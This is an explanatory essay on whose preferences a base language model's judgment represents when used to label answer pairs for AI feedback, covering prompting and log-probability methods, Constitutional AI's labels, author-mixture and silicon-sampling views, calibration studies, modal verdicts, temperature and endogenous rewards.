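# Whose preferences a base model's judgment represents

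## How a pretrained model is asked to judge

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible continuation is. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people. A researcher can use such a program as a judge by giving it a document that contains a question, two candidate answers and a request to name the better one, then reading the verdict from the continuation. Since 2022, AI developers have used these verdicts to train other models, where they previously used verdicts from paid human raters. A human rater's verdict records that rater's preference, but it is harder to say whose preference a verdict records when it comes from a program that has learned only to continue other people's writing.

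### Base models and post-trained models

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

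p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁).

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the documents in the collection receive as high a probability as possible. Multiplying many small token probabilities is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.69 to the total, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.61. The closer a text's log-probability is to zero, the more probable the text.

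A base model has had only this training. It continues documents, only some of which answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, returns two sentences on Bush and his terms of office. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It typically combines imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) on tasks whose answers a program can check.

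### From human labels to AI feedback

Training on preferences requires comparisons. An annotator, a person who labels or compares texts for training or testing, reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. One model, asked who the South African president is, answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. When several annotators see the same pair, they may disagree. Developers can store the result as a hard label, which keeps only the winner, or a soft label, which keeps the proportions, such as 60% for answer A and 40% for answer B.

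Annotators cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually fit a reward model to the labels. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one score for any answer. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to about 0.88. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards answers with high scores. Each answer's single score has to represent everyone who supplied labels, which is a problem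 when those people disagree.

With AI feedback, a model supplies the preference labels and the rest of the process can stay the same. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this a major new trend in alignment. Cost is a large part of the appeal. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In their experiments on summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators liked models trained on AI labels about as often as those trained on human labels. This result concerns the quality of the trained models and doesn't show whose preferences the AI labels contained.

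### Asking the model to choose

Researchers usually obtain a label by prompting the model for one. Lee and colleagues at Google assembled a prompt from a description of the task, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", after which the natural next token is "1" or "2". They took the log-probabilities of both tokens, rather than having the model generate one, and applied a softmax, which here rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

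Suppose the model assigns probability 0.45 to "1", 0.30 to "2", and the remaining 0.25 to everything else, including words such as "Both" or "Neither". Rescaling gives a preference probability of 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 for answer 1, which leaves 0.4 for answer 2. The pair [0.6, 0.4] serves directly as a soft label. Rescaling discards any probability the model assigned to a tie or a refusal.

The order of the answers also affects which one the model favours. Lee and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counted how often it favoured the same position both times. This happened in 18% of pairs for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 and 56% for the smallest. In those cases, the largest version favoured the first position 94% of the time, while the smallest favoured the second 99% of the time.

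Their remedy was to average the two runs. This cancels a constant tilt towards one position, but it also makes quite different judgments look alike. A model that gives answer A a probability of 0.6 in both orders gets the same soft label, 0.6, as a model that gives it 0.95 in one order and 0.25 in the other. The label is reasonable evidence of a mild preference only in the first case. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a stricter treatment, in which a judge labelled every pair in two passes and the researchers kept only the consistent pairs, 307 out of 382, as hard labels. This removes unstable verdicts and probably many close calls too.

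Lee and colleagues also had the model write out its reasons first. They appended the reasons to the prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. On the summarisation task, this raised agreement with human labels by between half a point and one and a half points. Every PaLM 2 labeler had already gone through instruction tuning, though not reinforcement learning, which limits what the results can show about base models.

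### Comparing the probabilities of the answers

A researcher can also infer a model's preference between two answers without asking for a verdict. The prompt contains only the question. The researcher appends answer A and sums the log-probabilities of its tokens, does the same for answer B, and counts the answer with the higher total as preferred.

The two methods can give very different results, as in this invented example. Someone asks what to do about a bicycle chain that keeps slipping. Answer A explains how to check the chain for wear in twenty tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.5. Answer B is "Buy a new bike", which is four tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.3. When asked to choose, the model gives A a preference probability of 0.75.

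| Reading | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability when asked to choose | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
| Total log-probability of the answer | −13.9 | −4.8 | B |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.69 | −1.20 | A |

B's total probability is higher by a factor of about 8,500, mostly because B is short and every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty for length and reverses the result.

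An option's wording can distort its score, as its length can. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" comes out ahead. Their correction adjusts for a phrase's rarity by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens raised it to 77.2%. No single correction was best on every test, so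 a "preference" measured this way depends partly on the formula.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain the problem more generally in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat the probability of a sentence as a product of how likely anyone is to want to express its message and how well formed the sentence is. "He went to the store herself" may therefore be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia. Comparing probabilities isolates grammar only when the two sentences carry nearly the same message. Rival answers to a question rarely do, so the problem should be worse for judgments of quality.

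Linguists have compared prompted judgments with directly measured probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that the two differed in six models, and differed more as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 newer open models, base and post-trained, with up to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they took the difference in log-probability and also asked the model to answer "1" or "2", averaging over both orders much as Lee and colleagues did. Both methods picked the grammatical sentence well above chance, but their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement),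 was only around 0.25. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, while larger ones did better with prompting.

These experiments compare pairs of almost identical sentences, one of which is grammatically correct, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is for long answers. They do show that the methods draw on different information. The probability of an answer reflects how often text like the question is followed by text like the answer, and people write plenty of replies that they would not call good. The preference probability reflects what follows text that sets out a comparison, which is closer to what people write when they evaluate. AI feedback in the form of preference labels generally relies on asking the model which answer is better.

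### The labels in Constitutional AI

The best-known use of a base model as a judge is in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers first had an existing assistant criticise and revise its own harmful replies, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model produced pairs of replies to prompts designed to provoke harm, and a separate "feedback model" compared the replies in each pair. The feedback model's prompt began with worked examples, followed in the same format by the conversation, one of sixteen written principles drawn at random, the replies as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers normalised the probabilities of (A) and (B) and used them as soft labels for training a reward model.

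In the paper, people supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the feedback model supplied the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. In the basic version of the method, the feedback model was purely pretrained, but it was still directed by principles, one of which was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

In a second version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering. Bai and colleagues switched to an assistant already trained on human helpfulness labels for this version, because it wrote better reasoning. It usually named the winner in its reasoning, so the probability that followed was almost always close to 0 or 1. Training on these values made the assistants drift towards extreme replies, so the researchers clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A probability of 98% became 60%, and 3% became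 40%. A band of 20% to 80% helped slightly, but the narrower one helped more. A 60% label from this version therefore mostly reflects a setting that the researchers chose because it trained better assistants, and doesn't measure how divided opinion was. The basic version needed no clamp, and soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained model's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given 70% are right about 70% of the time.

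### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Recently published recipes rely on post-trained judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists the models that labelled its preference data, and all are chat models or agents, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and, for harder tasks, models with web search. Other developers train a judge for the purpose. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a judge that its developers built on Qwen2.5-32B and then used to label preferences for another model. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard training lets a judge write freely before its verdict and rewards it when the verdict matches a reference label. The prompt in *RM-OPD* (2026) is typical. It is a chat message that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, write a short critique, and then answer A or B. A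 single run yields a hard label, so the developer has to sample many runs to find out whether the choice was close.

Some preference data is now labeled without comparing the two answers. The developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) built pairs by matching a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the quantities. A GPT model judged 125,000 pairs, and in another 125,000 a fixed rule labeled the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

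A base model is simpler to study than a post-trained judge because its preferences can come only from its training text, the prompt and quirks of the judging procedure. Post-training adds the influence of particular annotators, written criteria or reference labels.

### Five answers

Suppose a researcher shows a base model two answers in both orders and obtains a preference probability of 0.6 for answer A. There are five accounts of what this probability represents.

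- It reports the spread of opinion among writers, so that roughly 60% of the people who might have written such a verdict would choose A.
- It reports the view of the most typical writer, who favours A, and the remaining 40% does not measure a minority.
- It belongs to whichever author the prompt suggests, and a prompt that sounded like a different kind of person could turn 0.6 into 0.3.
- It is evidence about a standard that people share, and 0.6 expresses how strongly the text supports the claim that A is better by that standard.
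- It represents no group of people, because word frequencies, answer order and other accidents of prediction produce a number that matches nobody's opinion.

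## The view that it reports the spread of opinion among writers

Much of the argument for reading a preference probability as the share of writers who hold that preference is mathematical, because it starts from the quantity that pretraining minimises. The rest depends on assumptions about the text, the model and the prompt, and researchers have tested several of these.

### Why training favours matching proportions

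Pretraining lowers a quantity called cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, take the log-probability that the model gave it and reverse the sign. The average of these numbers is the cross-entropy, or loss. Suppose one context occurs 100 times, and writers continue it with "A" 60 times and with "B" 40 times. A model that gives "A" a probability of q has an average loss in that context of

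−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

At q = 0.9 the loss is 0.98, because the model gave the 40 continuations with "B" a very low probability. At q = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.6, which matches the writers' proportions. Giving the more common answer too high a probability can therefore produce a larger loss than treating both answers as equally likely.

The same holds for any number of possible continuations, since

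cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text.

The entropy measures how varied the writers' continuations are, and no model can change it, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the writers' proportions, and it is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, the entropy is 0.67, and a model with q = 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.31. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that with enough representative text and training that converges, a base model's probabilities approach the proportions in which people continue a given context.

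Few contexts occur 100 times in the training data, and a prompt that compares two newly written answers has usually never occurred there. The model has to extrapolate from similar passages, so it can only estimate what writers would have written, which is less reliable than counting what they actually wrote.

### The author mixture

People continue the same words differently because they have different beliefs, moods and goals, most of which the text leaves unstated. Kang and colleagues write z for this hidden state of the author and treat the writers' proportions as an average over it:

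p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Here c is the context and u is a continuation. p(z | c) is the probability that the author of such a context is in state z, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this author continues with u. The integral is the author mixture, and it becomes a weighted sum when there are only a few kinds of author.

Suppose a prompt asks which of two answers about a wine stain is better. Answer A is a one-line tip and answer B is a page of instructions. The prompt could plausibly come from three kinds of author, all invented:

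| Likely author | Weight | Probability of choosing A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried householder | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 |
| Professional cleaner | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Chemist | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| All authors | 1.00 | | 0.445 |

If 445 of 1,000 writers would choose A, an ideal base model should give A a preference probability of 0.445. The soft label [0.445, 0.555] represents this split.

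The figure gives the share of verdicts, not how opinion is divided among the writers. A population in which everyone was nearly indifferent and chose A 44.5% of the time would produce the same label as these three groups with their strong views. The weights also reflect the amount of text rather than the number of people. A cleaner who has posted a hundred comparisons of stain removers adds a hundred times as much to the training text as one who posted once, and a householder who never posted adds nothing.

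### Argyle's silicon samples

The idea that one model contains many groups' opinions became influential through political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using OpenAI's base model GPT-3 as a stand-in for survey respondents. Their central assumption was that the model's text comes from a combination of many distributions, and that a suitable prompt can pick out a particular group's.

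However, they did not trust the model's own mix of people, because internet users are not a cross-section of the electorate. In their notation, a model's forecast of votes V combines P(V | B), how people with background B vote, with P(B), how common each background is. They replaced the model's P(B) with backgrounds from a real survey, the American National Election Studies, and called this silicon sampling. In the stain example, this would mean keeping the third column of the table and replacing the second. If the population of interest were 80% householders, 15% cleaners and 5% chemists, the share for A would rise from 0.445 to 0.745.

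For each respondent, Argyle and colleagues wrote a first-person backstory covering traits such as race, age, ideology and party, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They then recorded the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two candidates' names. Averaged over the sample, GPT-3's probability for the Republican in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 for the respondents themselves. GPT-3's average was 0.432 in 2016 and 0.472 in 2020, compared with 0.477 and 0.412 for the respondents. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended.

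With any probability above 0.5 counted as a Republican vote, GPT-3's predictions matched the votes of 85% to 89% of respondents, depending on the year. The match was 97% among strong partisans, but among independents it was 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections, not far above chance. The backstory included party and ideology, which are strong predictors of an American's vote. Few facts about a person predict as well which of two explanations that person will like.

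Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data. In another study, people read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of human lists but only 52.8% of GPT-3's, so GPT-3's lists lacked some of the information about the writer.

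These results support one half of the author mixture, since GPT-3 in 2022 often reproduced a group's answers about American politics when the prompt specified an author from that group. They provide no evidence for the other half, the weight the model gives each kind of author, because Argyle and colleagues replaced those weights with their own. A preference probability taken from an ordinary prompt depends on the model's own weighting, so it can be read as public opinion only if the writers resemble the public.

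Members of the same research group later tested six newer open base models in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025). In each prompt, a speaker named a group they belonged to and said that they liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group. The model then wrote the speaker's opinion of that second group, which was consistent with the stated attitude nearly 80% of the time. This is easier than predicting an attitude, but it confirms that newer base models also continue text in keeping with the author the text describes.

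### How well models match human dialogue

Even with ideal writers, the argument depends on the model fitting their text closely. Kang and colleagues tested this fit on conversations. They took contexts from five English-language collections, removed the next human turn, and had each model write eight replacements. They used seven open base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which were instructed to continue as the user.

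One of their measures was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally probable tokens. If a model has learned the human distribution, its own samples and real human replies come from the same distribution, so they should have about the same perplexity.

Their other measure, MAUVE, converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts similar replies into bins, and compares how the human and model replies spread across the bins. A score of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. The results for one base model, Qwen2.5-14B, are typical of the larger ones:

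| Conversations | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on its own replies | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 |
| WildChat (people and chatbots) | 3.8 | 7.4 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat (people and chatbots) | 3.5 | 6.2 | 0.95 |
| MultiWOZ (bookings and enquiries) | 5.1 | 6.3 | 0.71 |
| DialOp (trip planning) | 12.3 | 8.1 | 0.56 |

On Reddit, the base models' perplexities ranged from 10.7 to 14.7 for human replies and from 16.5 to 23.3 for their own. Kang and colleagues describe this as near-parity, which seems generous because in the chatbot conversations the model's own replies were almost twice as perplexing as the human ones. The post-trained models were much further from parity. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 32.2 on human Reddit replies and 2.8 on its own, so it wrote within a narrow range, and real users' replies often fell outside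 it.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same excess of randomness in base models' longer texts. Using models of up to 72 billion parameters, they compared the entropy of generated articles, stories and code with the loss on human versions. The entropy was higher, and the gap widened as the text went on, because each odd token becomes part of the context for the next. For articles and stories, larger models were barely better. Their simplified theory predicts that, for stories, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The problem affects a preference probability less, because a researcher reads the verdict from a single token and errors can't build up. They can if the model writes out its reasons before the verdict.

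### Shares for a single question

Perplexity and MAUVE, as Kang and colleagues used them, cannot show that a model knows how opinion divides on a particular question. Each context came with one human reply, and MAUVE pools the replies from all contexts before comparing them. For example, 90% of people might say yes to half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and 10% might say yes to the other half. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time would have a perplexity of 2 on both the human replies and its own, and its pooled replies would match the human pool exactly, even though it is wrong about the split on every question. A model that knew the true shares would have a perplexity of 1.4 on both. The perplexity on human replies therefore matters, as well as whether it matches the perplexity on the model's own replies, but nobody knows how low it could go for Reddit.

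Research on calibration gives stronger theoretical support but has a similar gap. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its loss, and they argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement. The argument requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

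In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, with 50 responses sampled per question, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in mathematics, as did preference training in a set of related models.

The same pressure should apply to opinions. If writers chose A in 60% of the contexts where a model gave it a probability of 70%, the model could reduce its loss by adjusting that probability. But calibration is an average over questions. The model that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because humans reply "yes" in half of all cases. Nakkiran and colleagues also scored answers against a single correct one, so their results concern the probability that an answer is right, not the share of writers who hold a minority opinion.

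Testing the shares directly requires many people's responses to the same context. Psychologists have such data from the cloze task, in which participants see an unfinished sentence and supply the next word. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) describes this task as the traditional way to estimate how predictable a word is. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) took 3,085 sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people, and compared the answers with probabilities from the Pythia family of base models.

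After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answer from people was "hive", while the largest model's was "swarm". Across all the openings, the share of people who gave a word correlated at 0.49 with the probability that model gave it. Words that 75% of people gave received a probability of only about 0.25. With 100 respondents, a share of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. Rescaling the model's probabilities over only the words people had given did not remove the shortfall, except perhaps for words that nearly everyone gave. Researchers rescale the probabilities of "1" and "2" in much the same way to get a preference probability.

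This is the most direct evidence against the claim that base models reproduce shares, but it comes from small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and the fit generally improved with size. The 100 participants also did not write Pythia's training text, and people may choose words differently when filling a gap in an experiment than when composing a sentence. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) had earlier found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all reproduced human variability in next words poorly, and that a standard calibration score did not reveal this.

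### Whether people write verdicts in this form

Predicting a reply in a conversation is different from predicting a judgment of two replies. A Reddit user who likes a comment may upvote it and write nothing, which leaves no written judgment for a model to learn from. Kang and colleagues make the related point that language models learn from what people say they do, which can differ from what they actually do. A model could match human dialogue perfectly and still have learned little that helps it choose between two answers in a prompt.

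*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested the lettered format on 43 models, the newest from the Llama 3 generation. The study used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and compared the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". The base models' answers, averaged over different orders of the options, were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size.

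One question asked whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months. Most respondents answered no, but the base models were near an even split between yes and no. Unrepresentative training text cannot explain this, because no plausible mix of writers includes so many people who recently gave birth. The author mixture view wrongly predicted that the models would favor "no" by a large majority.

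This test included GPT-3, the model that came close to the real vote shares in the study by Argyle and colleagues. Their prompts gave a detailed description of an author and an unfinished sentence of a kind that people often write. The census prompt had neither, so comparing the two studies does not separate the effect of the missing author from that of the lettered options. The format can work, since Nakkiran and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with a correct answer. Judgments of quality probably fall between the two cases, because people write reviews and argue about which of two explanations is better, but rarely answer with a letter.

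The remaining assumption is that the prompt doesn't specify a kind of author, so the model averages over everyone who might be writing. The prompts in Constitutional AI did specify one, since they included the question of which reply a wise and ethical person would more likely give. A researcher could drop such wording and present the comparison as a forum reply or a magazine review, where people do give verdicts. But each forum or magazine attracts its own kind of contributor, so making the document more natural also narrows the range of people whose opinions the model averages.

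## The view that it reports the most typical writer

A simpler view is that a base model's judgment is that of the most typical writer, or the modal writer, since statisticians call the most common value in a collection the mode. This view considers only which answer the model prefers, whereas reading the preference probability as a share gives every kind of author some part in the result. In the wine stain example, the model gave the one-line tip (answer A) a preference probability of 0.445. On this view, the typical writer would prefer the page of instructions (answer B), and the 0.445 would be noise around that judgment.

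### Three meanings of "modal writer"

"The most typical writer" can refer to the most common kind of author, the most common verdict or the most predictable text. In the stain example, the most common kind of author is the hurried householder, who has a weight of 0.40 and chooses A 90% of the time. But the most common verdict is B, with a probability of 0.555, because cleaners and chemists together outnumber householders and mostly choose B. A hard label would therefore assign B a probability of 1, even though the most common kind of author would probably have chosen A.

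Which type of author is most common also depends on how finely the population is divided. If householders are split into tenants and owners, with a weight of 0.20 each, the professional cleaner becomes the most common author and the "typical writer" now prefers B, even though no one's opinion has changed and the model's output is the same. Regrouping doesn't change which verdict is most common, so the most common verdict is the more useful notion, but the majority who hold it come from several groups and may not resemble any one kind of person.

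Which answer is most predictable depends on its text, not on anyone's opinion of it. Length can decide the result, as with the bicycle chain answers. If the tip has 15 tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 and the page of instructions has 300 with a typical probability of 0.6, the tip has the higher total log-probability (−18.1 against −153.2), but the instructions have the higher log-probability per token (−0.51 against −1.20).

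| Meaning of "modal" | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| Commonest kind of author | A |
| Commonest verdict | B |
| Most predictable text, in total | A |
| Most predictable text, per token | B |

### Temperature

Researchers can move gradually from the full distribution to the mode with a setting called temperature, written T. For a choice between two answers, it changes the preference probability p(A) to

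p(A)^(1/T) / (p(A)^(1/T) + p(B)^(1/T)).

Temperature affects the gap between the two answers' probabilities but not which answer is more likely. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives A a probability of 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.308), or about 0.39. At 0.1, A falls to about 0.10, and as the temperature approaches zero, B's probability approaches 1. Raising the temperature to 2 brings A up to 0.47.

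Pretraining fits the model's probabilities at temperature 1, where minority preferences keep their share of the probability. Someone has to lower the temperature or store a hard label to single out the mode, the most common preference. This weakens the view as a description of what a base model's preference probability means, but a researcher might still have good reasons to use the mode.

### When the mode beats every writer

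The best of these reasons is that a majority can cancel out individual mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that learns from several experts, each equally likely to have supplied any given example. The paper's theory assumes unlimited data, so the model's probabilities equal the average of the experts' probabilities. It also gives every output a reward. At temperature 1, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's.

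A lower temperature can change this. Suppose two chess players choose among ten moves in each position, only one of which is good. One player always finds the good move in openings and picks at random in endgames, while the other does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings, each player finds the good move 55% of the time. A model that averages the two gives the good move a probability of 0.55 in every position and each of the other moves 0.05. At temperature 1 it does no better than the players, but close to temperature 0 it picks the good move every time.

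Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any number of such specialists, as long as the test covers at least two of their specialities. It also works for a single expert who sometimes makes random mistakes. In general, sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms every expert if and only if always choosing the most probable output also outperforms them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models on records of online chess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players, which they link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

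Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this cancelling of mistakes "skill denoising" and describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. In skill selection, people write more about what they know, so the training text on each topic comes mostly from those who understand it. Lawyers, for example, comment more often than others on questions of law. The author mixture already gives them more weight on those questions, so a majority vote isn't needed. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts that no single source knew in full.

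The experiments used simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the individual experts' accuracy.

### Errors and tastes

These results depend on everyone having the same reward function. A weak chess player who blunders still wanted to win, so outvoting the blunder gives them a move they would have wanted. But outvoting a householder who chooses the one-line tip may not correct a mistake, because the householder has less time than the cleaner and wants a different kind of answer.

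The mode still has something to recommend it. Suppose a website has to show everyone the same answer. Showing B gives 55.5% of the writers the answer they would choose, while picking at random in the model's proportions does so only 50.6% of the time. But the gain goes to some groups at the expense of another:

| Writer | Gets their choice if the site always shows B | Gets their choice if the site picks in proportion |
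|---|---|---|
| Hurried householder | 10% | 46% |
| Professional cleaner | 90% | 54% |
| Chemist | 80% | 53% |

Tastes also tend to persist from one question to the next. Someone who wants a short answer about wine stains will probably want a short answer about bicycle chains too, so always following the majority can mean overruling the same people every time. Chess players' errors, by contrast, cancel because two players rarely make the same blunder in the same position.

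Even when there is a correct answer, people's errors may not be independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, and when they do, the most common verdict is the misconception. A preference probability of 0.445 could come from people who all want the same thing and often misjudge it, or from groups who want different things and judge correctly. To tell which, a researcher would need further evidence, such as whether people change their verdicts after learning the relevant facts.

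### Likelihood as a reward

There is a separate, mathematical argument that the most predictable text is the preferred text. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that every model trained to predict text already contains a reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Here the behaviour is writing, and each token is an action.

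The method assumes that writers seek reward with some randomness. After the text s, a writer chooses the token a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α),

where the sum runs over every token a′ in the vocabulary. Q(s, a) is the total reward the writer can expect after choosing a, including a bonus for keeping options open, and α controls how random the choice is. To infer Q, the method looks for the values that make the observed writing as probable as possible.

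A language model uses the same formula to compute its probabilities from raw scores called logits. Pretraining also adjusts those scores to make the observed writing as probable as possible. The two problems are therefore identical, and a trained model's logits are a solution for Q.

The reward for a single token then follows. Let V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α) be the value of continuing from s, and let s′ be the text after adding a. The token's reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′), which equals

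r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Adding this up over an answer cancels all the values except the one for the prompt:

reward of the answer = α × log-probability of the answer + V(prompt).

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so this reward ranks them by total log-probability. In the stain example, with α = 1, the one-line tip (A) leads by about 135 points. With that lead, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a probability close to 1 of being preferred, although the verdict is more likely to be B.

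The result depends on the assumption about how writers choose their words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the requirement as training data made up of "near-optimal expert demonstrations". If writers do choose their words near-optimally, common answers are common because they are good. But on the web, an answer can also be common because it is short, easy to write or widely copied. *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the derivation and interprets the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data, but the derivation doesn't distinguish consistent text from text that is merely frequent.

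Li and colleagues also prove that, if the assumption holds, the inferred preference probabilities differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for a 200-token answer with α = 1, this limit is informative only if ε is below 0.01.

The same proof covers prompted verdicts. Li and colleagues note that when a researcher asks whether an answer is correct, the log-probability of "Yes" is also an endogenous reward. In the stain example, with α = 1, the formula for a choice between A and B returns the preference probability of 0.445. The theory supports both ways of reading a preference, so it can't be used to decide which to believe when they disagree.

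Li and colleagues' main test used RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs for evaluating reward models. The endogenous reward picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best conventional reward model they tested (70.1%). Its accuracy was 84.7% on chat but only 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. However, they used a post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its likelihoods already reflected further training on how an assistant should answer.

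The scores also departed from the theory. Each token counted 7% less than the one before, until the weight reached a floor of 3% at about the fiftieth token. This weighting gave the opening of an answer most of the influence and meant that the values in the derivation no longer cancelled.

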